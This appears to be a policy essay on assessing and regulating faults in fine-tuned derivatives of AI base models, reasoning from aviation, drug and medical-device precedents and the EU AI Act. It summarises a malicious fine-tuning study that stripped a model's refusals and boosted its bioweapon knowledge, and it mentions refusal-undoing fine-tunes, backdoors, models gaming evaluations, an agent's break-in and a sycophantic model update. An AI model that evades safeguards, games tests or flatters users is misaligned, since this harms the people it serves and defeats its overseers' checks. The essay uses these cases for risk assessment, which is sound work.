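The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, can act before a second aircraft fails. Under its *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a binding order when it finds an unsafe condition in one product and judges that others built to the same type design probably have or will develop the same problem. The type design is the approved drawings and specifications from which a manufacturer builds each copy.

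A crack in one aircraft's wing is therefore not enough for the FAA to act on every aircraft of that type. It can do so if the shape of the wing caused the crack, even where other aircraft have no crack yet. But if a mechanic caused it by drilling in the wrong place, there is no reason to expect it in other aircraft. This is close to the distinction between a fault in a base model and a fault that one developer's fine-tuning introduced.

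An FAA order can leave the aircraft in service and require an inspection, a repair, or a limit on how owners use it. Owners can also propose another solution and use it if the FAA agrees that it is safe enough.

The rules on modified aircraft are especially relevant to AI. An order still applies if the owner has altered the aircraft, even in the area the order addresses. If the alteration affects the owner's ability to do the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve a different method. The request must either show that the alteration removed the unsafe condition or propose specific steps to deal with it. The FAA does not have to show that the fault survived each owner's changes.

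A similar order for Gemma might have required anyone offering a derivative that answers questions about real people to test it on a standard set of such questions and fix it if it invented accusations. The maker of a Gemma model that sorts emails could have replied that the model outputs only folder names.

The FAA's system depends on owners registering their aircraft and mechanics recording their changes. On Hugging Face, fewer than a third of models name a base model, and even a model card written in good faith may omit most of what its author did. A regulator could easily write an equivalent order for AI models but would struggle to find everyone it applied to.

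### Other accidents as evidence

In American product-liability trials, a lawyer who wants to use other accidents to prove a defect normally has to show that those accidents happened under substantially similar circumstances. This test determines whether the jury may hear about the accidents, and the jury still has to decide whether the product was defective.

In *Cooper Tire & Rubber Co. v. Crosby*, a 2001 Georgia case, Crosby blamed a car crash on a tyre whose belts had separated. Crosby wanted to use the company's statistics on tyres that other customers had returned. The trial judge excluded them and an appeal court disagreed, but the Georgia Supreme Court sided with the trial judge because Crosby had not shown that the other customers returned their tyres for a substantially similar reason.

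By the same logic, a list of every incident involving a Qwen derivative would be weak evidence about any particular derivative. A list of derivatives that made the same error in converting drug doses would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the base model made it too.

Courts generally require less similarity between the accidents when a lawyer uses earlier ones to show that a company was on notice of a danger. Similarly, if one derivative of an AI model gives a user instructions for making a weapon, that can be strong evidence that the upstream developer should have started testing, even though it may be weak evidence that a particular sibling would do the same.

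A lack of known accidents can also mislead. In *Forrest v. Beloit Corporation* (Third Circuit, 2005), Paul Forrest suffered severe, permanent injuries when his arm got stuck between two rollers at a paper mill where he worked. The manufacturer called two mill employees to testify about the absence of earlier accidents, and the jury found for the manufacturer. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge should not have allowed that testimony. Forrest had objected that the manufacturer's witnesses knew of no database or log that tracked such injuries.

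The same objection applies to most derivatives with a clean record. If 5,000 people run a model on their own computers and nobody collects reports of harm, the lack of reports is almost no evidence that the model is safe. A year without known harm on a hosted service that reviews its logs is much stronger evidence.

### Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex

In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of serious cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes. Celebrex (celecoxib) and Bextra (valdecoxib) also worked mainly by blocking an enzyme called COX-2. Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in its *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib* to remove both drugs immediately because of their cardiovascular risks. Americans filled more than 36 million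 prescriptions for the two drugs in 2004.

In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, FDA officials Jenkins and Seligman (2005) concluded that Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex all increased cardiovascular risk compared with a placebo. They could not rank the three drugs by risk. They also thought the evidence was best read as showing a risk across the much larger class of anti-inflammatory painkillers, which includes ibuprofen.

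Jenkins and Seligman considered more than class membership when recommending which drugs to withdraw. They recommended a prominent warning on every prescription drug in the class, with extra information on Celebrex's label, but recommended withdrawing only Bextra. It caused more serious and potentially life-threatening skin reactions than the other COX-2 drugs and had no demonstrated advantage over the alternatives. The FDA then asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, to withdraw Bextra, and also cited the lack of adequate data on its cardiovascular safety.

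The evidence on Celebrex was mixed. In a trial on preventing colon polyps, patients on the lower dose had 2.5 times the cardiovascular risk of those on a placebo, and patients on the higher dose had 3.4 times the risk. A nearly identical trial, which used a different dosing schedule, found almost no increase. Celebrex had long-term trials, but nobody had run one comparing Bextra with a placebo or older painkillers.

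The FDA used the evidence about the class to justify a warning and the evidence about Bextra to justify a withdrawal. But patients kept taking Celebrex while the FDA waited for better data, and some would have been harmed if the more worrying trial was right. An AI developer that keeps related models available with a warning takes the same kind of risk, and could harm other people as well as users.

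The decision also took account of what each drug was good for. A derivative is in a similar position to Bextra if its maker has never tested it and another model can do everything it does. Withdrawing a derivative that hospitals rely on and that has mixed test results would be harder to justify. But most derivatives have had no safety tests, so withdrawing models for lack of evidence alone would remove nearly the whole family.

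### Does an ancestor's recall predict a descendant's?

Medical devices offer a rare chance to measure whether related products tend to share faults. Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Researchers can use these references to build family trees of devices, then check FDA records to see which devices were later recalled.

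In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) started with 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA uses this class, its most serious, for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers could identify the predecessors of 127 devices, and 56 of those 127 devices (44.1 per cent) had relied on a predecessor with a Class I recall of its own.

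Manufacturers had used 104 of the 156 devices to support 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices that relied on a predecessor with such a recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one as matched devices that did not. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 3.6 to 11.4, is wide but well above 1.

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) found a weaker pattern in a larger sample, 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. It also counted less serious recalls. By the end of 2020, 11.4 per cent of the devices had been recalled. The probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices that cited three or more predecessors under recall than for devices that cited none, which would put their risk at roughly one in five. Having several recalled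 predecessors was a good reason to inspect a device, but a rule that withdrew every such device would mostly have withdrawn devices with no recall of their own.

The FDA responded that there had been fewer than 150 such serious recalls in five years, compared with more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway, according to *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023). That is a fair point about the pathway as a whole, but it doesn't explain why serious recalls were so concentrated in certain device families.

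Inherited design faults may explain the results, but neither study proves that they do. Some kinds of device may be more dangerous than others, or get closer scrutiny after a first recall. A manufacturer with poor quality control may also have used its own earlier devices as predecessors. Comparing similar devices removes some of these differences but probably not all.

Each new device may differ only slightly from the earlier one its maker cites, but a chain of small changes can produce a device quite unlike its ancestor. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* examines this problem. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each and found no public clinical data for any of them in the FDA's records. Changes can also accumulate in model families. Most of the Granite 3.1 derivatives came from another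 derivative, so several people may have changed a model before it reached its current user.

Applying the figure of 6.4 to AI models would be a mistake. A newer medical device may contain no part of the device it cites, while a fine-tuned model normally keeps most of its base model's weights almost unchanged. Ancestry could therefore be a better predictor in AI than in medicine when the concern is dangerous knowledge. It may be a much worse predictor of refusals, because sibling models varied so much in the experiments.

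In 2023 the FDA proposed advising manufacturers to choose predecessors without a design-related recall. Alexander Everhart suggested in a University of Minnesota research brief that manufacturers citing a recalled device should explain more explicitly why theirs doesn't raise the same concerns. Everhart's suggestion would be easy to copy for AI. If a base model has a known fault, anyone publishing a derivative could state in a line of the model card whether they tested for it and what they found.

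### Copies, light fine-tunes and heavily retrained models

The production-series rule fits an unmodified copy of a model better than it fits a pacemaker. One pacemaker may have a good seal and the next a bad one, but two copies of the same weights contain the same numbers. If someone has shown that the weights contain a dangerous fault, testing another copy would add almost nothing. A hub can find exact copies, even renamed ones, by computing a short fingerprint of each file and comparing the results.

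The software around a copy of a model can still affect how safe it is. OpenAI relied on this when it kept GPT-5.6 Sol available after the Hugging Face break-in. A company that runs a faulty model behind a filter should therefore have a chance to show that the filter works. Someone offering the weights for download could not make that argument, since whoever downloads them can leave the filter out.

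For a light fine-tune, the aviation rule seems the best starting point if the fault is in the base model. The developer or hub would assume that the fault survived, but the derivative's maker could show otherwise. This would be easier than for a pacemaker, because anyone with the weights can test a model without damaging it. Running a few hundred questions about drug doses might take an hour. If the fault came from another derivative's fine-tuning, the developer or hub would not assume that this one shares it, just as a mechanic's mistake on one aircraft is no reason to inspect all the others.

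A backdoor with an unknown trigger is much harder to rule out, because the maker's test results would prove little. If the possible damage were also severe, as with a coding model that many banks use, there would be a good case for treating all lightly modified versions as defective until someone found the trigger. Such a backdoor resembles the pacemaker case more closely than most AI faults do, because the danger there was also high and nobody could easily check an individual device.

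A heavily retrained model should be judged mainly on its own test results, as the FDA judged Bextra and Celebrex. Cursor's Composer 2 is one such model. Cursor says that its base model, Kimi K2.5, accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make it. A serious fault in Kimi K2.5 would have been a good reason to warn Cursor's customers and test Composer 2 quickly, but it would not have shown that Composer 2 had the same fault.

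The amount of retraining is only a rough guide to whether it affected the particular fault, which is what matters. Training on ten harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, while weeks of training on computer code might leave its knowledge of pathogens largely intact. The European Union's directive has its own test for substantial modification, but that test mainly helps to settle who is liable.

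Outsiders often will not know what the maker changed. The FAA leaves the burden on the person who made the change, which works well for a company that wants to keep selling its product, but an anonymous uploader may never reply. If so, a hub could compare the derivative's weights with the base model's and test for the fault itself if the model is popular enough to justify the effort, or restrict the model if it is not.

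All the product rules also depend on reaching the product or its owner. Doctors could contact the patients who had the suspect pacemakers, and an aircraft owner who ignores an FAA directive commits a violation on every flight. Nobody can recall the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so an order covering a whole family of models would mainly bind model hubs, hosting companies and businesses that use derivatives openly. These are also the parties most likely to test a model when asked.

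## How should the risk of an individual derivative be assessed?

It is usually most useful to establish whether the fault came from the base model. Testing each model matters too, but a test can miss a fault, and a bad result matters less if other models already allow the same harm. Briefly suspending the whole family is reasonable when there is a serious chance that the base is at fault and leaving a faulty model in use would do much more damage than suspending it would.

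### From the incident to a decision

Suppose a company hosts a model that a customer fine-tuned to advise nurses, and the model recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine for a child. The company also hosts a hundred other fine-tuned versions of the same base model for other customers.

The company should first look for the source of the error. It can ask the base model the nurse's question, then the fine-tuned model on its own, then the complete app. If the base model also gets the dose wrong, it is probably the source. If only the fine-tuned model does, the company should search the customer's training examples for wrong doses. The company should bear the burden of proof at this stage, because it wants to restrict other people's models and it has the base model, the logs and the training data. The upstream developer of an open-weight model has only the base model and whatever the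 derivative's maker agrees to share, so it will more often have to act without knowing the source.

The company then lists the models that could share the cause. If the error is in the base model, the list includes all hundred sibling models, though the company can leave one that sorts emails until later. If the error is in a public dataset, the list includes any model trained on that dataset, whatever its family. The company should have to give a reason for each entry. A model hub's list will have gaps because many makers declare neither their base model nor their training data.

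Each model on the list needs its own test for this fault, even if the base model has good results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that developers evaluate one specific model before release, but nothing ensures that anyone evaluates its derivatives before people use them. The company should supply the test, because it is unreasonable to expect a student who published a fine-tuned model to devise one for a fault that somebody else discovered. Whoever made the derivative should then have to run the test, much as the owner of an altered aircraft has to show the FAA that a known defect is gone.

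There should be a limit on how much testing anyone can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests asking whether a test is informative enough to be worth requiring, and whether a less burdensome one would be equally effective. After this incident, it would be fair to demand a test of a few hundred questions about children's doses, but not a full assessment of the model's usefulness for making weapons.

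If a model fails, its maker may argue that other models allow the same harm, that a filter catches the errors, or that users badly need the model. The maker should have to support each claim, for example by naming the other models and showing their results on the same test, and a filter counts only if users cannot remove it.

To decide what to do with a derivative, a hub could adapt the scheme for new open-weight releases in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it as researchers at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model for harmful purposes, and the developer releases the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or staggers access, and in the red zone it suspends the release. A hub could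 similarly leave a derivative up, limit who can download it, or remove it.

A hold should expire on a fixed date unless the company can justify extending it. Asking makers to wait while the company investigates is reasonable on the first day, but after a month the company has had time to run tests, and the burden of justifying the hold should be on it again. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear appeals, particularly if the company competes with the makers. A maker who has fixed a model should be able to get it retested quickly.

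*Beyond the Binary* proposes a stricter default for new releases, under which decisions about openness depend on demonstrated safety. The developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing the weights. Applying the same rule to derivatives already in use would suspend nearly all of them.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

An ordinary test measures a model as its developer released it, but an attacker can modify an open-weight model before using it. So before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make versions of it that were as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

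The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero and largely preserved its other abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another for hacking, on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, and also compared the biology version with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

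The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On open-ended questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

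The hacking training achieved little. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where an attack required a series of steps, no model succeeded without hints. Many of the failures had little to do with hacking, because the model mismanaged its time or gave up on promising approaches.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and it published the weights.

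The comparison probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added, because the rival open-weight models had not received the same malicious training. But the study may have understated how dangerous gpt-oss could become. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that attackers might get further with better tools, or by training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, although SecureBio helped with some of the tests.

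*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of open weights, but few developers do it. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model with published results from such tests run before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the testing practices the paper proposes, and most met none. After an incident, an assessor will usually have no worst-case results for the base model and will need to produce them.

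A worst-case study of a base model helps assess the risk of the whole family but does little to distinguish one derivative from another. If OpenAI's specialists could not get gpt-oss to the High level with a large budget, a hobbyist's derivative is unlikely to reach it. When the concern is deliberate misuse of open weights, assessing a derivative therefore often means assessing its base model. Individual assessment is much more useful for accidents, such as wrong advice about doses, and for hosted models whose weights users cannot change.

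### Marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models was a judgement about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out six steps for making one. The assessor describes the threat, including who would carry it out, then establishes how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences work. The assessor next presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could cope with the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right, but they did not show an added risk by themselves.

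One of Kapoor and colleagues' examples was sexual images of people who had not consented. Open-weight image generators had clearly made this abuse worse, because anyone could fine-tune one to depict a specific person. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of image generators in general. They favoured cracking down only on derivatives tailored to this abuse, which they considered both feasible and warranted.

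None of the six steps weighs a model's benefits. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, included them when it applied the idea to open weights in a July 2024 report. The report's *Background* chapter counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, exceeds what less capable AI models and other technologies such as search engines already bring, and comes from future releases, beyond what already-public models bring. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was broad consensus by January 2025 on judging the risks of openness this way.

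The third condition can give a misleading result when the model is a derivative. Suppose forty sibling models can all give the same dangerous instructions and no other model can. Each has a marginal risk of about zero, because removing it would leave the other thirty-nine available. Yet removing all forty would keep the instructions from everyone who had not already downloaded a copy. An assessor should leave the other suspect models out of the comparison, or assess the forty together.

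The result also depends on the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. The second baseline rises with every release. If each new model makes some disaster 5 per cent more likely than the last one did, each increase looks small, but after twenty models the disaster is 2.65 times as likely. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this the "boiling frog" effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of this build-up, and Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

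OpenAI's 2025 baseline is already out of date. No model in its study could get through the simulated networks unaided. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. A derivative that would have looked exceptional at hacking in 2025 might add nothing to what is available today.

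The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so one developer's share of an unacceptable risk may still be unacceptable. This objection is harder to apply to derivatives, because a family can have thousands of them and each one's share can look negligible. That is another reason to assess similar derivatives as a group.

Comparison with other models is mostly irrelevant to the risk of accidents. GovAI notes that harm from bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of people who use a model. A child who gets the wrong dose from the nursing model is no safer if a rival model makes the same mistake. NTIA itself cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Marginal risk is most useful for assessing deliberate misuse by people who would switch models if one became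 unavailable.

### Why passing a test does not prove safety

A test covers only a sample of what users will ask. If the nursing model answers 300 questions about doses correctly, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a model with that error rate would get all 300 right one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it answered 10,000 such questions a day at that error rate, it would give about 100 wrong doses daily.

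A model may also score low because the assessor failed to bring out what it can do. The released gpt-oss scored zero on questions that its fine-tuned version answered better than experts, so the zero reflected its refusals, not its knowledge. A low score can be just as misleading after a developer has suppressed dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading suppression methods.

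Testing every possible modification would be too expensive. Someone can merge a model with another, compress it, or fine-tune it on different data, for longer, or with different settings. An attacker needs only one of these changes to work, and Casper and colleagues report that safeguards which withstand some of them can fail against others. Nobody yet knows which few tests would be enough.

The most advanced models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. A small model for sorting emails is unlikely to do this, but this behavior is a serious problem with the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face.

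Even an accurate test result goes out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change to its data, training, architecture, tools or release method. A pass for the nursing model would not cover a later version that can look up patient records and order from the hospital pharmacy.

### A worked example

The company with the nursing model and its hundred siblings can combine these uncertainties in a simple calculation, using invented numbers. When the error comes to light, the company puts the chance that the fault lies in the base at *q* = 0.3. If the base is at fault, a sibling has a 0.6 chance of making the same error. If the base is sound, the chance is 0.02. The risk for a sibling that nobody has tested is:

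0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.194

The company's test catches 80 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. The probability that a sibling is faulty and passes is 0.194 × 0.2 = 0.039, and the probability that it is sound and passes is 0.806 × 0.95 = 0.766. The chance that a sibling is faulty after a pass is therefore 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.766), or about 0.048. After a failed test it is about 0.79. Roughly one in five of the models that fail would be sound, so the company should retest any model that fails before withdrawing it permanently.

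One sibling's result is also evidence about the others. A sibling passes 50 per cent of the time if the base is at fault and 93.5 per cent of the time if it is not. A pass therefore lowers *q* from 0.3 to about 0.19 (0.3 × 0.5 / 0.8045) and the risk for untested siblings to about 0.13.

Suppose leaving a faulty model in service is ten times as bad as holding a model. If holding a sibling causes a loss of 1 unit, leaving it in service causes an expected loss of 10 units multiplied by its risk, so the company should hold any sibling whose risk is above 0.1.

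| What the company learns | Chance that the base is at fault | Risk for an untested sibling | Hold untested siblings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.19 | Yes |
| One sibling passes | 0.19 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Two siblings pass | 0.11 | 0.08 | No |
| One sibling fails | 0.77 | 0.47 | Yes |
| An investigation largely clears the base | 0.02 | 0.03 | No |

With these numbers, the company should hold all hundred siblings at first, release each one that passes, and release the rest once two have passed and none has failed. If an investigation lowers *q* to 0.02, the company should release them all without testing any, because that one investigation reduces every sibling's risk to about 0.03, which is lower than the risk after a pass.

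The calculation assumes that, once the company knows whether the base model is at fault, it can learn nothing more about one sibling from another's result. This assumption would be wrong for two siblings whose makers used the same medical dataset, and a second pass would then be less reassuring than the table implies. The company should first test siblings with different makers and different training data.

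### The case for holding the whole family

A company can suspend a hundred models much faster than it can test them. Until the results arrive, each untested model carries an expected loss of 1.94 units if the company keeps it in service and 1 unit if the company suspends it.

The average risk of 0.194 also does not show how bad the outcome could be. About 60 of the hundred siblings are faulty if the base is at fault, and about 2 if it is not. The company therefore faces a 30 per cent chance of dozens of hospitals receiving wrong doses in the same week. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, a flaw can cause failures across all of them at once. A hospital can usually cope with one faulty tool, but it may struggle if its backup comes from the same family.

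Unlike a death, a hold can be reversed. Casper and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but that could not undo any harm already caused.

But this argument can justify too many suspensions. If a faulty model did 100 times as much harm as a hold, the company should hold any model with a risk above 0.01. Siblings that had passed the test would stay suspended, and so would siblings whose base was certainly sound, because their risk is still 0.02. Unrelated models with the same risk would also have to be suspended. Anyone who relies on the harm being this great has to accept these suspensions or show that the fault is much rarer in unrelated models.

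### The case against

Most of the people who lose access have done nothing wrong. On average, 81 of the hundred siblings are sound, though the most likely number is about 98. A clinic might rely on one of the sound ones to translate for patients, and may switch to something worse during the hold. An estimate of the harm a hold does has to include this kind of disruption.

Testing also costs money, and many makers of derivatives are students or small firms. In the example, holding all hundred models costs 100 units. Testing them all and holding only those that fail costs about 58 units, mostly from faulty models that the test misses, plus the price of the tests. Testing every model is therefore worthwhile if each test costs less than about 40% of the cost of a hold. The company usually needs far fewer tests, because among ten siblings it should expect about five failures if the base is at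 fault and fewer than one if it is not.

The most serious objection is that the evidence may be weak. The 0.3 is a guess made under pressure, and a company that fears bad publicity will be tempted to guess high. An automatic rule would also be easy to abuse. If one harmful derivative were enough to suspend every model fine-tuned from the same base, anyone could disrupt a competitor by fine-tuning that base to cause harm.

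Makers may not know in advance what they would have to prove. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that legislators, agencies and courts interpret acceptable risk in very different ways. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release. Before any incident, a company or hub could publish its threshold for holds and its method for estimating *q*. Other people could then check the estimate, though it might still be inaccurate.

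### The assumptions that decide

| Assumption | Value in the example | An initial hold is justified only if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the base is at fault | 0.3 | Above about 0.14 |
| Chance that a sibling shares a fault in the base | 0.6 | Above about 0.29 |
| Cost of a faulty model compared with a hold | 10 times | Above about 5 times |
| Share of the harm that a hold prevents | All of it | Above about 52 per cent |

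Each threshold assumes that the other values stay the same. The chance that the base is at fault matters most in practice, because the company can often revise its estimate within hours by putting the original question to the base model. If the base gives the same wrong dose, the case is strong for an immediate hold on every sibling that gives medical advice. If it gives the right dose every time, the case for a hold is weak.

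The chance that sibling models share the fault depends on the kind of fault. Dangerous knowledge in a base model usually survives fine-tuning, so 0.6 may be too low for that kind. But 0.6 could be much too high for a weakness in refusals, because refusal behavior varies widely between siblings.

Open weights mainly affect how much harm a hold prevents. Suspending downloads from a hub does not affect people who already have copies. For an accidental fault, this hardly changes the comparison, because those people get no protection from the hold but can still use the model. Misuse is different, because honest users will mostly respect the hold while people who want to do harm look for another copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal from hubs a significant barrier for many casual misusers but not for motivated ones. If determined attackers would cause most of the harm,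 and they could get a copy elsewhere or use an equally capable model from another family, a hold could well prevent less than half of the harm. It would then be better to leave the hundred siblings available while the company tested them, even with a 30 per cent chance that the base was at fault.

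## Who is legally responsible for a fine-tuned model?

In the European Union, the upstream developer usually keeps the regulatory duties for a lightly fine-tuned model, but someone the model injures may be able to claim compensation from the fine-tuner, the upstream developer or both. California mostly requires developers to disclose information and leaves compensation to the courts. A developer that might have to pay for harm caused by its model's derivatives has a stronger reason to investigate them after an incident, although the risk of liability sometimes discourages investigation.

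### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the organisation that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The provider must then also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

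The Act does not specify when a fine-tuner becomes a provider. Under the guidelines, this happens only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. It chose a ratio because the same fine-tuning takes more computing on a larger model.

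Suppose a developer trained a base model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A common approximation for the number of operations used in training is 6 × weights × tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. A hospital that fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of medical text uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0007 per cent of the original computing. To become a provider under this test, the hospital would have to use more than a third of the original computing, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which means training on more than 5 trillion tokens.

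Very few fine-tuners reach this threshold, but Cursor may have. It said that the base model, Kimi K2.5, accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2, which means that Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the base model. That is about nine times the threshold, so Cursor would probably be the provider of Composer 2 under EU law.

A fine-tuner who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute has to use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the base model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. In the 70-billion-weight example, the fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 63 times lower than the one based on actual training compute. An upstream developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make it easier for others to become providers by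 accident.

A new provider's duties normally cover only the modification, so the provider documents what it changed and which data it added. If the base model poses systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to pose it too, and the new provider must itself notify the Commission and assess the risk.

With hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear whether the customer or the company modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case, and it considers control of the weights an important factor. The company could therefore remain the provider no matter how much training the customer paid for.

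### Small changes that alter the risk

The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether it has made a model dangerous. Ten harmful examples were enough to undo a leading commercial model's refusals. If each example had 500 tokens and the model trained on them five times, it would have processed 25,000 tokens, one 200-millionth of the threshold for the 70-billion-weight model.

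The European Commission could treat a small but dangerous change to a model as significant, because it accepts that computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do and uses the one-third figure only as an indicator. But the Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third figure as the test, so most developers will reasonably rely on that number. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

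The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for changes below the threshold. This seems to imply that the original provider is responsible, even though it did not make the change. Orrick sees a possible exception when the fine-tuner markets the model under its own name. If courts read that exception broadly, it could apply to a large share of the derivatives on model hubs.

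It is also unclear whether successive changes are counted together. If one developer adds training worth 20 per cent of the original computing, and a second developer builds on the result and adds another 20 per cent, the combined total exceeds a third, although neither developer's share does. Orrick notes that the guidelines leave this open even when the same developer makes both changes, and advises developers to keep a running total.

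The Act does not require fine-tuners to tell the original provider what they have done. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports of modifications, secure the right to audit them and limit which ones are allowed. A company that hosts its customers' models can insist on such terms. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot negotiate with the people who download it, and strict terms could disqualify the model from the Act's open-source exemption. That exemption removes most documentation duties for models without systemic risk, provided that anyone can use, modify and share the model freely. The Commission would still allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but requiring a separate commercial licence, as Moonshot AI does for some large businesses that use Kimi K3, would disqualify a model.

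### Recalls, and what changed in 2026

According to the European Commission's page *Article 93*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may first hold a structured dialogue, and it can make a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk legally binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Gemma 3, have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties.

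These requests go to providers, so the one-third rule also affects which models a recall can cover. If Cursor is the provider of Composer 2, a recall of Kimi K2.5 would not cover it, and the Commission would have to send Cursor a separate request. A lightly fine-tuned model presumably still counts as a version of its base, so a recall of the base might cover it. But the request would go to the upstream developer, which cannot delete other people's copies. A student who had published a light fine-tune would probably not be a provider, so the Commission could not use Article 93 against the student.

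The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 93 unchanged. It did give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, more power over AI systems, meaning products built on models. The Office now supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it can withdraw or recall them. Google's own use of Gemma in AI Studio would be an example. National authorities normally supervise an app that one company builds on another's model. A fault in a widely used base model could therefore involve the AI Office and regulators in many countries at once.

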